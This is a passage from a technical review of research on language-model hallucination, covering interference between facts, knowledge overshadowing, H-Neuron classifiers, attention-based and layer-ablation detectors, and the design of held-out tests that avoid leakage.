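Errors spread mainly between tasks with similar wording. This varies overlap directly, but between the texts and not between internal representations of facts.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

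Overlapping keys and reduced attention could be parts of the same process. Before the model answers, the vector at the end of the prompt contains information about both the name and the wording of the question. Suppose that the name contributes a vector of length *a*, the wording contributes one of length *t*, and the two are at right angles. For two questions with identical wording and unrelated names, the overlap is

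*t*² / (*a*² + *t*²)

If *a* and *t* are equal, the overlap is 0.5. If the model attends less to the name and *a* falls by half, the overlap rises to 0.8. Less attention to names would therefore make questions of the same kind look more alike, and each new fact would interfere more with the old ones.

But two of Kaplan and colleagues' results limit how much attention can explain. First, identifiers caused little forgetting, even though they appeared in questions with the same wording as the name-like places. If learning unfamiliar facts always taught the model to neglect names, identifiers should have caused similar forgetting. Second, when Kaplan and colleagues trained only the MLP layers, accuracy on known facts still fell to 78.2%, compared with 78.0% after training the whole model. Forgetting therefore did not require changes to the attention layers' weights, although attention patterns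 could still have changed because those layers received different inputs.

The training conditions also differed. Kaplan and colleagues included known facts in the training data and trained until the model had learned the new ones. Dang and colleagues usually stopped after three epochs, before the model had learned most of the new facts, and found the most damage when all the training facts of one kind were new. At that stage, a model may do better by guessing a typical answer than by using an unfamiliar name. Measuring attention to the names in Kaplan and colleagues' four conditions would show whether it falls as overlap rises.

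### When a common association displaces a rarer one

Interference can also occur when a model learns all the facts together. If most questions with similar wording have the same answer, the model may give that answer to the exceptions. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. For example, a model may name Beijing as China's most important economic centre because it has learned to associate important Chinese cities strongly with the capital.

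Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, used a method called PhantomCircuit to study how overshadowing develops. They trained Pythia models from scratch on groups of random token sequences. Every sequence in a group began with the same four tokens. Each group had 5, 25 or 100 common sequences, in which the fifth token varied but the answer was always the same. It also had one rare sequence, with another fifth token and a different answer.

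They measured overshadowing by dividing the rate of the common answer on rare prompts by its rate on common prompts:

RO = *P*(common answer | rare prompt) / *P*(common answer | common prompt)

In many of the runs, this ratio approached 100% early in training and later fell to zero. The linear memory can reproduce both stages. If each of the five input tokens contributes equally to the key and different tokens have vectors at right angles, two prompts that share four tokens have an overlap of 0.8. After the memory stores five common sequences and one rare one with equal strength, the rare prompt's score is 5 × 0.8 = 4 for the common answer and 1 for the correct answer.

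Further training can correct this by strengthening the rare fact. At a strength of 4.5, the rare answer scores 4.5 on its own prompt, and the common answer scores 4. On each common prompt, the common answer scores 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2 and the rare answer scores 4.5 × 0.8 = 3.6. The memory now returns the correct answer to all six prompts, though their keys overlap as much as before.

Huang and colleagues' measurements of training error fit this explanation. At first, the rare sequences accounted for only a small part of the total error, so training mostly improved the common answers. As those improved, the rare sequences made up more of the remaining error and the model began to learn them.

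Surprisingly, the model recovered faster when the imbalance was greater. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's fixed size of 2.6 million tokens. At six tokens per sequence, that is enough for about 72,000 groups with five common sequences each, but only about 4,300 groups with 100. The greater imbalance left the model with far fewer exceptions to learn. Because the imbalance and the number of exceptions changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance. It also didn't vary overlap, since rare and common prompts always shared four of their five tokens.

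### PhantomCircuit and the number of edges

PhantomCircuit then looks for the connections, or edges, that help the model distinguish a rare prompt from a common one. It uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the method Cheng and colleagues used to predict unlearning difficulty. This method scores each edge by its influence on *M*, the rare answer's score minus the common answer's. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

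Attention heads that focused on the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit as overshadowing declined, and some of them disappeared when it increased. Huang and colleagues counted a head as focused on that token if it gave the token more than 0.2 of its attention, the share each token would get if attention were split equally across a five-token prompt. In one case, a head in layer 5 passed information about the token to the MLP layer, after which the correct answer ranked above the common one.

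Huang and colleagues tested these heads in Pythia 410M and GPT-2 Medium after fine-tuning both models on invented facts written in ordinary English. Removing the 10% of heads with the highest attention scores lowered *M* by about 1 point, which was often enough to change the answer. They don't report the effect of removing the same number of other heads, so it is unclear how specific this effect is to the high-scoring heads.

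They also tried to correct overshadowed answers by changing the number of edges in the circuit. They built circuits of increasing size, found the size range with the highest *M*, and searched that range for the best number of edges. In four published cases, the selected circuit ranked the rare answer above the common one, reversing the full model's ranking. For a prompt about "psionic wave emitters", for example, *M* rose from −0.745 to 2.490.

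This doesn't mean that facts with fewer edges are more reliable, because the researchers chose the number of edges separately for each prompt to favour the rare answer. *M* also peaked at several different numbers of edges, so removing more edges sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

The method automatically identifies the two competing answers from how the model's predictions change when words are deleted from the prompt. It could therefore work even when the right answer isn't known, but four successful cases don't show how often it picks the wrong competitors or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson's experiments raise a similar problem, because strengthening a chosen token can make it the model's top prediction even where there was no sign that the model had the answer.

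Evidence from ordinary pretrained models is much more limited. Huang and colleagues compared the prompts "The name of this North Korean politician is" and "The name of this North Korean singer is", with Kim Jong Un and Hyon Song-wol as the expected answers. In Pythia 410M and GPT-2 Medium, reducing the number of edges increased attention to "politician" and "singer" and favoured the singer's name. But both prompts have more than one correct answer, and a single pair of prompts can't establish a general pattern.

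In another example, OLMo 7B continued a prompt about a scientist "not famous for theory of relativity" with "Albert". Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists provide broader evidence of such errors, but do not show that shared representations cause them.

### Reused and shortened paths

*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) applies a related idea to questions that require several steps. It represents knowledge as a graph in which each link is a permitted step from one item to another. A model may have to find a path using only the links listed in the prompt, or using links it memorised in training.

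The mathematics concerns the number of possible problems. To form a smaller graph from a large one, one can choose any subset *U* of its nodes and any of the links between them. If *E*[*U*] is the set of those links, the total number of smaller graphs is

Σ 2^|*E*[*U*]|

summed over every possible *U*. With ten nodes and a link in each direction between every pair, there are 90 links, so the subset containing all ten nodes gives 2⁹⁰ graphs by itself. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of such a space. This helps explain why following the links in a prompt is hard to learn, but it doesn't prove that a model will hallucinate or predict how often.

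To see what happens during training, Dai and colleagues trained small models with the Llama 2 architecture from scratch. They derived 225,808 smaller graphs and nearly four million examples from a ten-node graph. They checked whether each link in the model's answer existed in the full graph and whether the answer followed the prompt.

The model learned the full graph before it learned to follow the prompts. Early in training, it often used links that were in the full graph but missing from the prompt, an error the researchers call path reuse. When they trained on 0.1% of the examples instead of 20%, the error persisted however long training continued. They varied the amount of training data, not the overlap between paths. The errors were failures to follow the prompt, not factual hallucinations.

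Path compression is closer to factual hallucination because the model has to rely on memorised links. After learning that David leads to John and John leads to Kim, it may skip John and link David directly to Kim. Dai and colleagues found that accuracy could decline later in training, and that the wrong answers tended to be nodes several steps away. Nodes with many outgoing links also became more common among the wrong answers. They attribute this to the model turning frequently used paths into shortcuts.

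In these graphs, any link that isn't in the original is an error. With real facts, whether a shortcut is false depends on the relation. Milan is in Lombardy and Lombardy is in Italy, so it is correct to skip Lombardy and say that Milan is in Italy. But if Anna is Maria's mother and Maria is Julia's mother, it is false to skip Maria and say that Anna is Julia's mother. A graph with only one kind of link can't show whether a model learns to tell these cases apart.

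## Can the activity of particular neurons, heads or layers predict a hallucination?

A hallucination detector needs only activity inside the model that differs between right and wrong answers, so it can work without any information about how the model stores facts. Researchers have looked for such activity in small groups of neurons, attention heads and bands of MLP layers.

Even if the activity of particular neurons predicts errors, that doesn't show that the distribution of knowledge does. Suppose a classifier detects wrong answers about capital cities from the activity of ten neurons. Those are only the neurons the classifier reads, and the model might still need five neurons to produce one capital and 5,000 to produce another. To learn whether spread predicts hallucination, researchers would have to compare the spread behind right answers with the spread behind wrong ones.

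### How H-Neurons are selected

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons whose activity reveals that an answer is wrong. They studied six Mistral, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and selected neurons in four steps:

1. They had a model answer questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, ten times each with random sampling. They kept a question only if all ten answers were correct, or if all ten were wrong and none was a refusal. This gave 1,000 questions of each kind.
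2. GPT-4o marked the tokens that state the answer, to separate "Paris" from words such as "The answer is".
3. They calculated how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, both at the answer tokens and at the other tokens.
4. They trained a classifier on these contributions, with a penalty that makes it ignore nearly all the neurons.

A hallucination here is a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The filter removes questions the model sometimes gets right, but it doesn't test other wordings, so the model may know some of the facts it gets wrong.

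The third step uses a measure called CETT. If neuron *j* has activity *z*ⱼ and fixed pattern *w*ⱼ, and its layer's output is *h*, its contribution is

CETT = ‖*z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖

If one neuron adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), the output is (3, 4), which has length 5. Their contributions are 3/5 = 0.6 and 4/5 = 0.8. These don't sum to 1, so they are not shares of the output. They also ignore direction. If the first neuron added (−3, 0) instead, its contribution would still be 0.6, even though it would push the model in the opposite direction. CETT therefore measures how strongly a neuron acts, not whether it favours the right answer.

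Each response yields two lists of contributions, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over the rest. The classifier has to pick out the answer-token lists from wrong responses and reject all the others. (The printed formula for the labels has right and wrong reversed, but the text is clear.) It is a logistic regression, and training minimises

*L* = prediction error + λ Σ|θⱼ|

where θⱼ is the weight of neuron *j*. The second term, known as an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

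A larger λ leaves fewer neurons selected. Gao and colleagues chose the λ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This choice therefore favours neurons that can be suppressed with little loss of TriviaQA accuracy, as well as neurons that predict errors.

H-Neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand MLP neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 0.02 per thousand, or about nine of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons.

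Gao and colleagues trained the classifier only on TriviaQA. To test it, they sampled one answer per question and used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be correct half the time. The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models for this classifier and for one that uses the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Test questions | H-Neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
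| TriviaQA | 70.1–83.6% | 56.1–68.4% |
| NQ-Open (general questions) | 63.3–71.5% | 53.0–59.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 66.0–75.5% | 52.8–66.9% |
| Questions about invented things | 43.1–96.7% | 50.6–80.9% |

On the three sets of real questions, H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model, by 7 to 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that their activity predicts errors, including on questions from another source. But neurons chosen for their predictive value should beat random ones, and a comparison with a probe that uses all the neurons would have been more informative. The random neurons also did better than chance, so other neurons carry information about correctness too.

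The results for invented things are harder to interpret. One question is who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist. Presumably any response except a refusal or a correction counts as a hallucination, so a classifier could succeed by telling refusals from answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-Neuron classifier was right 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for random neurons. This contradicts the paper's statement that H-Neurons did better in every model and setting.

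Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The classifiers still ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance, with AUROCs above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. The pattern of activity therefore seems to develop during the initial training on text.

### Scaling the neurons

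Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopted a false statement from the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. All four generally became more common as the factor rose, though not at every step. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance, and that a model hallucinates partly because it complies with the expectation that it will answer.

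None of the four tests measures how often models give false answers to ordinary factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) measured this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*. They selected neurons with a similar method and scaled their activity in three models, using 200 held-out questions from each of six domains. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity changed it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant. They conclude that the neurons are markers of hallucination but not an effective way to control it.

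Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found a small effect in an unexpected direction. If H-Neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should make answers more accurate. The table gives the accuracy of the models, including MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma.

| Change to the neurons | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
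| None | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| H-Neurons off | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| H-Neurons doubled | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues take this to confirm that the H-Neurons have a causal effect, because the drop from the first row to the second is statistically significant in both models. However, their test compares suppressing the H-Neurons with normal activity, not with suppressing random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing random neurons causes a drop of 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the H-Neurons.

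The drop could still fit the compliance theory, because Cavus and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers. If suppressing the neurons makes a model less likely to guess, it may answer "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise have guessed correctly. Counting refusals separately from false answers would show whether refusals explain the drop.

### Transfer between domains

If H-Neurons detect hallucination in general, a classifier trained on trivia should also work on law or science. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a classifier on each of six tasks and tested each one on all six, in five models with three to eight billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models.

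| Training task | Form of the answer | Same task | Average on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Free text | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Identifying the holding of a legal case | Choice of five | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Judging the sentiment of financial statements | Choice of three | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| School science | Choice of four | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral judgement | Choice of two | 0.846 | 0.575 |
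| Finding security flaws in code | Choice of two | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The overall average was 0.783 on the same task and 0.563 on a different one. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that each domain has its own hallucination neurons, possibly because the model stores different kinds of knowledge in different places.

That goes further than the evidence. Vaddi and Vaddi label any wrong answer a hallucination, including a misjudged financial sentiment or moral question, so most of the tasks don't test whether a model can recall a fact. The tasks also differ in both subject and format. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both involve structured logical reasoning, but they are also the two tasks with four or five answer options. Comparing legal, scientific and financial facts, all asked as short open questions, would separate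 the effect of subject from that of format.

The study also calculates CETT differently from the original, keeping the sign of a neuron's activity and not dividing by the length of the layer's output. Some of its test sets are small, with only 26 answers for moral judgement in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for the same task can also differ widely. Llama's AUROC for financial sentiment is 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in a later robustness check.

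The selection of neurons was unstable. Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the training for each task with five random seeds and compared the selected neurons using the Jaccard index. The average was 0.467, which means two selections of equal size shared about 64% of their neurons. Asking the model to reason step by step also changed the selection. For trivia questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in one model and rose from 71 to 171 in another. If the selected neurons change this much within one task, finding different neurons for two tasks doesn't show that the tasks depend on different parts of the model.

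### Does the method select the same neurons?

Cavus and colleagues compared the selected neurons directly. They ran the selection separately on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, which all use open questions, so the form of the answer varied less than in the six-task study. In Gemma 3 4B, they selected between four and ten of the 348,160 neurons for each dataset. Gao and colleagues had selected about 35 in the same model.

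The new classifiers also predicted errors, with AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues report that the TriviaQA and BioASQ results exceed the original ones, but they compare their AUROC minus 0.5 with the original gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different measure. On TriviaQA, the new classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers, was 71.2%, while Gao and colleagues reported an accuracy of 76.9% for the same model and dataset.

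TriviaQA and BioASQ had four selected neurons in common, and TriviaQA and NQ-Open had one. BioASQ and NQ-Open had none, so no neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's selections. The overlap of four is far more than chance would produce with so many neurons to choose from. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and for MedGemma on BioASQ.

The next table sets the overlap beside the performance of the classifiers on datasets they were not trained on.

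| Trained on | Tested on | Neurons in common | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ | 4 | 0.868 | 78.1% |
| BioASQ | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.626 | 50.2% |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 1 | 0.721 | 65.3% |
| NQ-Open | TriviaQA | 1 | 0.684 | 62.2% |
| BioASQ | NQ-Open | 0 | 0.646 | 50.0% |
| NQ-Open | BioASQ | 0 | 0.809 | 54.0% |

Overlap predicts transfer poorly here. The classifier trained on NQ-Open ranked BioASQ answers well even though the two selections shared no neurons. The one trained on BioASQ did much worse on TriviaQA, although those selections shared four. The overlap and transfer columns correspond only approximately, because Cavus and colleagues measured them in partly separate runs, and the selected neurons can change from run to run.

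### Why transfer and overlap can differ

When neurons carry the same signal, a classifier trained with an L1 penalty can divide weight among them in different ways. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activity. A classifier that gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives each a weight of 1. The L1 penalty is also the same, since 2 + 0 = 1 + 1, so training does not favour either solution.

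In a real model, A and B are only nearly identical. A may be slightly more useful in one dataset and B in another, and a small difference is enough for the method to keep one and drop the other. The two selections then share no neurons, but a classifier that uses A still works on the second dataset because the activations of A and B rise and fall together there too.

Cavus and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method did not select, so most of these H-Neurons have close substitutes. Cavus and colleagues don't report how common this is among other neurons, so H-Neurons may not be unusual.

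They also resampled the training data and repeated the selection, which gave average Jaccard indices of 0.45 to 0.69. They then replaced the L1 penalty with the sum of squared weights. For A and B, this penalty is 2² + 0² = 4 if one neuron has all the weight and 1² + 1² = 2 if they split it equally, so it favors spreading weight over similar neurons. At most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons under the new penalty.

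Conversely, a classifier can fail on a new dataset even if the same neurons are informative in both. For example, a neuron might be active when a model answers "yes". If the model says "yes" too readily when asked whether code has a security flaw, most of its "yes" answers are wrong, and the neuron's activity predicts an error. If the model's mistakes on moral questions are mostly "no" answers, the same activity predicts a correct answer there. The method could select this neuron for both tasks, yet a classifier trained on one would rank answers to the other backwards.

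Vaddi and Vaddi found reversals of this kind. In Nemotron Mini 4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement. They suggest that the two tasks have opposing hallucination mechanisms, but a preference for one of two possible answers would be enough to cause the reversal.

A classifier can also rank new answers well but misclassify many of them because its threshold is wrong for the new data. The NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ but a balanced accuracy of only 54%. Anyone using it on biomedical questions would need some labelled biomedical answers to set a new threshold.

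These results undermine the idea that hallucinations come from a few special neurons. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that internal activity predicts errors, since all six transfers in the table had AUROCs above 0.5. But neither transfer nor overlap measures how widely a fact is spread. Unlike the knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues identified for individual facts in BERT, H-Neurons are selected across thousands of answers about unrelated subjects.

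### Attention that concentrates or spreads out

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, used attention heads instead of neurons. At each step, a head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. The measure is the KL divergence between this division and an equal division among all *T* tokens:

KL(*A* ‖ uniform) = log *T* − *H*(*A*)

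*H*(*A*) is the entropy of the head's attention. With four tokens, the divergence is 0 if the head attends equally to all of them, log 4 − log 2 = 0.69 if it divides its attention equally between two, and log 4 = 1.39 if it attends to only one. The divergence concerns the tokens a head attends to, so it is separate from the spread of a fact.

The method averages each head's divergence over the tokens of the generated answer. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then uses these averages to predict whether the answer is correct. The table gives AUROCs from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a dataset and tests on the rest.

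| Dataset | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, as multiple choice | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (questions with supporting text) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

TriviaQA is the closest of these to ordinary factual recall. Van Dijk cites an earlier probe on Llama's internal vectors that scored slightly higher there, at 0.850. The TriviaQA results for Llama and Mistral are identical to three decimal places in AUROC, accuracy and calibration, including the margins of error, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

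Part of the signal could come from answer length. The largest possible divergence is log *T*, which grows as the text gets longer. van Dijk tested the number of generated tokens as a predictor of correctness on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.36. The paper treats this as weak, but it means that shorter answers are more likely to be correct, and reversing the predictor raises the AUROC to 0.64. A logistic regression can do this by giving length a negative weight. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would show how much the attention pattern adds.

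The paper also reports that the signal is strongest at names and numbers. On TriviaQA, named entities made up 73% of the 1% of words with the highest divergence. However, they made up 67% of all 1,445 words in that analysis, and the top 1% is only about 15 words.

No head was selected in all four datasets, and only one, in Mistral's layer 31, was selected in three. As with H-Neurons, this could be because the L1 penalty chooses arbitrarily among similar heads. In support of that explanation, when van Dijk removed the 50 most heavily weighted heads from the predictor's input, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so the remaining heads contained enough information to replace them. The heads were not removed from the model itself, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs them to recall facts.

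No head was selected in all three models either, but this means little. The paper counts two heads as the same if they have the same layer and head number, and those numbers don't correspond between separately trained models. For example, head 18 in layer 13 of Llama has no particular relation to head 18 in layer 13 of Qwen.

van Dijk did not train on one dataset and test on another, so how well the scores transfer is unknown. The results support the claim that activity predicts errors within a dataset. The scattered selection of heads is evidence that many heads carry information about correctness, but it doesn't show that facts spread over more heads are more likely to go wrong.

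CHARM, a detector from ICLR 2026, applies a graph neural network to attention and other internal activity. Like attention divergence, it is relevant to whether activity predicts errors, but not to how facts are distributed in the model.

### A signal from a band of MLP layers

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, came closer to measuring what an answer depends on. They set the output of seven neighbouring MLP layers to zero and calculated how much less likely each token became:

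δ = log *P*(token) − log *P*(token with the layers off)

If the probability of "Estonia" falls from 0.6 to 0.006, δ is log 100, or about 4.6. A token whose probability barely depends on those layers has a δ near zero.

To choose the layers, the researchers zeroed five overlapping bands of seven layers, starting from layer 8, and tested each model on TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly. The correct answer lost the most probability when layers 12–18 were zeroed in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and layers 20–26 in Mistral 7B, though the peak was less distinct in Qwen. Bands this wide can locate the effect only roughly, and zeroing so many layers at once is a drastic change. The researchers also compared components. Zeroing MLP layers lowered the answer's log probability by an average of 9.6, compared with 3.9 for attention layers. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 9.6 makes the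 answer about 15,000 times less likely.

In correct answers, δ was high for names, numbers and the answer itself, and close to zero for function words such as "the". Ryu and colleagues then looked at incorrect answers to TruthfulQA. A language model had marked the false parts of these answers, and tokens in those parts had unusually high δ more often than other tokens did.

The comparison is limited because it leaves out correct answers. The false part of a sentence is usually a name, number or other content word, while the rest includes many function words. Content words have a higher δ even when they are true, so false parts would tend to have more spikes whether or not δ responds to falsehood. Comparing false names with true names would remove this problem.

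If such a comparison confirms the spikes, they would fit the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues described, in which a false answer depends on the same recall process as a true one. A very high δ would then indicate strong recall of the wrong information rather than a missing fact.

The researchers developed a method called DESCAPE that uses the signal to steer what a model writes. Calculating δ requires running the model twice, so they trained a small network to estimate it for each candidate token. DESCAPE penalizes tokens with an estimate above 3 and gives a bonus to those between 0.5 and 3. It tracks several possible continuations and adds these adjustments to their probabilities.

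The results were mixed. In Llama's generated biographies, the share of facts supported by a source rose from 47.1% to 67.2%. In Mistral's, it rose only from 47.0% to 47.9%, and in Qwen's from 40.7% to 40.8%. On TruthfulQA, Llama's informativeness score rose from 69.9% to 78.2%, but its share of truthful answers fell from 62.9% to 62.0%. These scores measure the whole method, including the search over several continuations, so they don't show how well δ predicts whether an answer is false.

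The signal measures how much a token depends on one band of layers, which makes it more relevant to the distribution of knowledge than the activity of H-Neurons. But Ryu and colleagues use the same band for every fact in a given model. A token that depends on one of the seven layers could have the same δ as one that depends on all seven.

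## What must a held-out test rule out?

Suppose a measure of the spread or entanglement of knowledge behind thousands of answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80. The distribution of knowledge might explain the result, but the predictor could also have been fitted on the same questions, or the measure might only reflect how well known each subject is. A held-out test may exclude some or all of these alternatives, depending on what the researchers keep out of training, what they compare the measure with and how they label the answers.

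### Six kinds of held-out data

The simplest split holds out individual prompts at random. This works badly when each question appears in several wordings. With four wordings per question and a fifth of the prompts held out, about 99% of test prompts (1 − 0.2³) will have at least one other wording in the training set. A predictor can then do well by matching a test prompt to another wording of the same question and copying its label, which is a form of leakage.

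The table lists six ways to split the data, roughly from easiest to hardest. In the examples, the predictor was fitted on questions that include "What is the capital of France?"

| New in the test | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Which city is the French capital?" | The predictor tolerates rewording, but it may have memorised the question |
| Fact | The currency of France | It works on other facts, but it may only have learned that the model does well on France |
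| Entity | The capital of Laos | It works on new subjects, but it may have learned that capitals are easy |
| Relation | The founder of a company, with no founders in training | It has learned more than which kinds of question are easy |
| Domain | The side effects of a medicine | It does not depend on one subject area |
| Model | The same questions, put to another model | The relationship is not peculiar to one model |

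To prevent leakage, all prompts that share a question, entity or source have to go on the same side of the split. Shah and colleagues grouped prompts by base question when they tested their graph score. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a model took an answer from its weights or from the prompt. They grouped prompts by Wikipedia article. Two passages from the same article could share many names and facts.

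The order in the table is approximate, because a new domain can be close to the old one or far from it. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that a hallucination detector fitted on two question-answering datasets had an average AUROC of 0.748 on a third, compared with 0.793 on the datasets it was fitted on. The drop was far larger for the H-Neuron classifiers that Vaddi and Vaddi tested across subjects.

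Researchers usually have to fit a new probe for each new model because positions in a vector, like the index numbers of attention heads, don't correspond between separately trained models. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a probe trained on Qwen3 0.6B and applied to Phi-3.5 with an AUROC of 0.990, but the two models' vectors have different lengths, so the researchers presumably refitted the probe. Spread, measured as the share of a model's layers that a fact needs, means roughly the same thing in every model, so researchers could fit a predictor on one model and test it unchanged on another.

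### Choosing layers and neurons

Leakage can also come from choices researchers make before calculating the final score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about correctness, and researchers test a probe on each layer with 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The standard error of each AUROC is about 0.04. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 0.58 on average by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller. Picking ten neurons out of hundreds of thousands the same way would inflate the score much more.

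The remedy is to choose the layer using only the training data. Villuri and colleagues tested whether models could judge if a conclusion follows from a set of premises, using 30 logical structures with 20 topics each. For each structure, they trained the probe on the other 29, chose its layer by a further split within those 29, and tested it on the structure left out. In the smallest model, they selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and the AUROC was within 0.001 of the one obtained without this precaution.

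*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports each probe's score at the layer with the highest average AUROC over three runs. The scores were 0.904–0.925 on the TruthfulQA dataset and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. Luck in choosing the layer can't explain scores that high, but differences in how the right and wrong answers are written might, which is a reason to include a baseline that uses only the text.

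### KEEN and the popularity baseline

An early attempt to predict accuracy before a model answers came from Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They took 3,472 entities and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each. Their probe, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of Entities), never receives the questions. The model reads a phrase such as "This document describes Napoleon", and the researchers rescale and average the vectors at the last token of the name from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. If *z* is the average, the predicted share of correct answers is

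σ(θ · *z*)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

On entities held out of training, the prediction's correlation with the model's accuracy was 0.58–0.68, depending on the model, so it explained 34–46% of the variation in accuracy between entities. The correlation was 0.50–0.63 for similar probes on the output of the last attention layer, and only 0.25–0.32 for Wikipedia page views.

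Popularity did badly partly because the researchers measured it in raw page views. A few famous entities have enormous page-view counts, and an ordinary correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line. Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views, with a threshold. For biographies written by Vicuna 13B, this raised popularity's correlation with factual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.65, almost level with KEEN's 0.66. KEEN kept its lead for the other models and tasks, but this example shows that a careless baseline can make a new measure look better than it is.

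KEEN gives every question about Napoleon the same score, so its AUROC among those questions is exactly 0.5. It can indicate that a model has little knowledge of Napoleon, but not which of the model's answers about him are wrong. Gottesman and Geva acknowledge this limit.

Another of their experiments separates stored knowledge from recall. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text about one entity at a time, which made the model less accurate about others. They selected 85 entities whose KEEN scores had not reflected the loss. Accuracy on these had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score went from 0.46 to 0.49. When the researchers moved the entities' vectors from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The model still encoded the facts but failed to recall them, so KEEN, which predicted what the model had stored, missed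 the new errors.

Popularity is a stronger alternative explanation for some errors than for others. Cheang and colleagues found that page views detect unassociated hallucinations well but do no better than chance on associated ones. *The Detectability Gap* also found that popularity did not explain hallucinations that a model repeats consistently. Popularity identified them with an AUROC of 0.41, a weak relationship in the opposite direction to the one tested. The fame of a wrong answer doesn't reliably predict hallucination either. When Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two scientists, the models hallucinated less often if the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

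It also matters how frequency is counted. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined models that assign codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in clinical text. A concept's frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries had a correlation of −0.039 with how often the models hallucinated its code. The correlation is statistically significant but explains less than 0.2% of the variation. However, the task requires knowing which code belongs to a concept, and even a common diagnosis may rarely appear in print beside its code. Counting how often the subject and answer occur together would be a fairer test of frequency.

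### Confidence, agreement and a plain probe

Other rival predictors can be computed from the model's own output. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of an answer were under the model. To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers to the same question, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero if all ten samples name Paris, and it rises as the answers disagree more. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested both measures on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using another language model to judge the answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

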